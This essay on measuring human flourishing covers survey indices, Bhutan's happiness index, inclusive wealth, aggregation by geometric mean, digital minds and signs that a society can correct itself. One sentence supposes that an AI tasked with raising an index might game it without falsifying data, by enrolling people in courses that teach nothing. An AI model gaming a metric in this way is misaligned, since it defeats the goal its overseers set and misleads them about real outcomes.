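*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from a survey of more than 200,000 people in 21 countries and Hong Kong, who rated aspects of their own lives such as happiness, health, sense of purpose, character, relationships and financial security. Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest, although Japan is much richer and its people live much longer. Perhaps the Japanese are flourishing less, or perhaps they are more reluctant to give themselves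 high marks. The researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years, which will help show changes over time, because a person who is modest one year will probably be modest the next.

The wording of survey questions also matters. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* compares asking people how satisfied they are with asking where they stand on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. VanderWeele said in Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public* that the question is no longer whether flourishing can be measured. That seems too confident, since the study measures how people describe their lives.

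Bhutan's government aims for Gross National Happiness, which it measures with a survey of 33 indicators, from sleep to political participation. A person counts as happy if they reach a sufficient level on about two-thirds of the indicators, after weighting. The index is 1 minus the product of the share of people who aren't happy and the average share of indicators on which those people fall short. In 2022 it was 1 − 0.519 × 0.422, or 0.781, up from 0.756 in 2015. But the survey covers only people who live in Bhutan, so it leaves out the about 100,000 people of Nepali descent who fled or were driven out in the early 1990s. They left after the government had made the majority's dress and code of etiquette compulsory, and one of the 33 indicators concerns that code.

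Inclusive wealth measures what a society can pass on. It is the combined value of produced goods such as machines and buildings, people's health and skills, and nature, with each valued by how much one more unit would add to wellbeing now and later. The economist Partha Dasgupta reported in a 2021 review for the British government that produced capital per person roughly doubled between 1992 and 2014, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. Total wealth can rise in such a period even if people are destroying something they can't replace, which the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls a "sustainability mirage". Valuing the parts also requires forecasting what later generations will care about.

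The British economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut" keeps its measures separate instead of adding them up. It has an inner ring of basic needs, such as food and a political voice, and an outer ring of ecological limits, and a society should stay between the two. In a 2025 update, Andrew Fanning and Raworth found that world GDP more than doubled between 2000 and 2022. Deprivation fell, but it would have to fall five times as fast to meet everyone's needs by 2030, and ecological damage grew. The doughnut makes every failure visible. But it treats all societies between the rings alike, so it can't distinguish common-sense utopia from anything better, and its outer ring covers the limits of only one planet.

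### How one bad score should count

The UN's expert group proposed 31 indicators in May 2026, but its members couldn't agree on a headline number to sum them up. Governments also disagree about whether to have no headline number, one or a few (United Nations, 2026). They will now negotiate a General Assembly resolution.

It is easy to see why they disagree. Suppose we score two societies on health, freedom and how they treat animals and digital minds.

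| | Health | Freedom | Other minds | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Society B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Society A has the higher average, but B has the higher geometric mean (the cube root of the product), because one very low score reduces the geometric mean more than the average. Taking a cube root never changes the order, so the geometric mean ranks societies the same way as the earlier model of multiplied factors. UNDP switched from the average to the geometric mean in 2010 so that high income could no longer make up so easily for poor health.

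But the geometric mean depends on where zero is set on each scale. If UNDP set zero for health at a life expectancy of 40 instead of 20, Benin's health score would fall from 0.628 to 0.462 and its index from 0.515 to 0.465, though nobody in Benin would be less healthy. The weights are also a choice. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls equal weights "essentially arbitrary" because they treat a unit of health as worth a unit of education without justification.

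Averages across people raise a similar problem. Adjusting for inequality lowers Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437, but UNDP admits that the adjustment ignores whether the same people are worse off in several ways. If half the population is poor and half dies young, the score is the same whether the two halves are the same people or different people.

### What breaks after advanced AI

Suppose ten billion people rate their lives at 6 out of 10, and a company then creates ninety billion digital workers who all answer 10. The average rises to 9.6, though no human's life has improved. If the workers really are content, the world may be better, but their approval raises the same doubts as any engineered preference. If the company only trained them to say they are content, their answers are not evidence that they are. Developers already influence what chatbots say about their feelings. Researchers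 could look for other evidence, such as whether a system gives up rewards to avoid certain tasks, but a developer could train that behavior too.

Statistics that don't count digital minds as people could make a civilization look better off than it is. In 1860 enslaved Americans had a market value of around $3 billion, more than the country's railroads and factories combined. A tally of national wealth based on the owners' accounts would have counted slavery among the country's greatest assets. Measuring wealth in a way that treats digital minds as machines would repeat that mistake, because the total would rise with every mind that somebody owned. Simply counting them as people doesn't work either, because a billion minds that each ran for one pleasant afternoon would drastically lower a country's life expectancy.

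People also game measures that matter to them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries by how easy it was to run a company there, after investigators reported that staff had altered data to improve China's position. The economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with satellite measurements of their lights at night, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their growth by about a third, so that 3% growth is reported as 4%. An AI in charge of raising an index might not need to falsify anything. For instance, it could raise expected years of schooling by enrolling everyone in courses that teach them nothing.

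Energy use is harder to fake. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted possible civilizations by whether they used the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Carl Sagan later made this a continuous scale:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10, where *P* is power in watts.

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, so it scores about 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. A common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people, each using ten times as much energy as an American does now, would score 1. A galaxy full of suffering could score 3. Kardashev was interested in which civilizations we might detect, and the happiness of their inhabitants doesn't matter for that purpose. On a linear view, energy limits both how good and how bad a civilization could be.

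### Signs that a society can correct itself

A society can do well on measures of present welfare and still be unable to find its mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen made this point by comparing China and India. By 1980 people in China lived roughly ten years longer than people in India, thanks largely to better basic health care. But between 1959 and 1961 China had a famine that killed tens of millions, and India has had nothing like it since independence. Sen thought a free press and opposition parties explained much of the difference, because with them no Indian government could have ignored such a disaster for three years. India's press did much less about ordinary hunger, which rarely makes headlines, so open debate doesn't correct every error.

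Several thinkers have proposed judging institutions by how well they correct errors. Popper wanted to replace the question of who should rule with the question of how people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. The physicist David Deutsch applies the same test to institutions generally. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), studied how members show that an organization is failing them, either by leaving or by complaining. Forethought's essay proposes similar conditions for viatopia, such as keeping options open.

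Dissent is hard to measure where it is dangerous, but researchers can use a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with, and the other half do the same with a sensitive statement added. If the first group agrees with 2.1 on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed whether they do. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used this method in China. Support for the Communist Party was above 90% when they asked directly, but between 50% and 70% with the lists. A gap like that is a bad sign whatever one thinks of the party, because fear keeps people from telling the government what they think.

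A low rate of departure can also mislead. Around three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and very few left afterward because the wall stopped them. It is more informative to measure how much people would lose in money, work and contact with family by leaving, and how many of those who want to leave do so. People in Bhutan were able to leave, and about 1.5% of the population moved to Australia in the year to mid-2023, even though the country's happiness index had just risen. They may have been happy in Bhutan but wanted higher pay.

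One could measure reversibility by counting the major decisions that expire unless people renew them and recording how long it takes to undo the others. The United States ended its constitutional ban on alcohol after less than fourteen years. Grants of star systems could also be made reversible if they were leases instead of permanent titles. But a society that can easily reverse its mistakes may also remove its protections, as Germany did in 1933.

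Political scientists measure how widely power is spread by squaring each holder's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is the effective number of holders. Five equal holders give 1 / (5 × 0.2²) = 5. If one has 80% and the other four have 5% each, the result is about 1.5. But the formula can overstate how widely power is spread, because five governments that all rely on the same AI for advice may count as five while all making the same mistakes.

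The hardest sign to measure is whether a society finds its own moral errors. One possible measure is the time between the first serious argument against a practice and the end of that practice. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men. He didn't dare to publish it, and England kept the punishment until 1967. A society that had let him publish might have ended it sooner. But one can apply this measure only afterward, and only if one agrees that the change was a correction. Hanson might see it as another case of the winning side approving of its own values.

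None of the UN group's 31 indicators covers elections, press freedom or the right to protest. People the group consulted had warned against politically sensitive indicators, and governments that would do badly on them have a say in what the UN adopts. The group includes confidence in the civil service as a sign of healthy institutions, but the Chinese results suggest that people may report more confidence where criticism is risky.

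### Whose values do these signs assume?

A critic can object that dissent, exit and dispersed power are themselves liberal values. A Hutterite elder might see young people leaving as a failure, and al-Farabi thought that a city where everyone does as they please also produces every vice. Someone who believes that God has revealed how to live may think the basic rules need no correction, even if people fall short of them.

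The usual reply is that anyone who might be wrong has a reason to want a way of finding out. The strength of that reason depends on how likely a society's present values are to be right and how likely open debate is to lead it to the right ones. A society with a 40% chance of already holding the right values should keep debating if debate would give it a 60% chance of ending up with them. A society that is 95% sure of its values and expects debate to lead people astray will prefer to lock those values in. So the signs aren't neutral, since anyone who uses them assumes that open debate is more reliable than a society's present convictions.

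History gives some support to that assumption, because many societies that were sure of themselves were wrong, including by the standards of most religious believers today. This isn't proof, and debate may become less reliable if AI makes persuasion easy. But even the elder may find some of these signs useful. If he says the colony's members stay because they believe, he can test this by offering them their share of the property if they leave.
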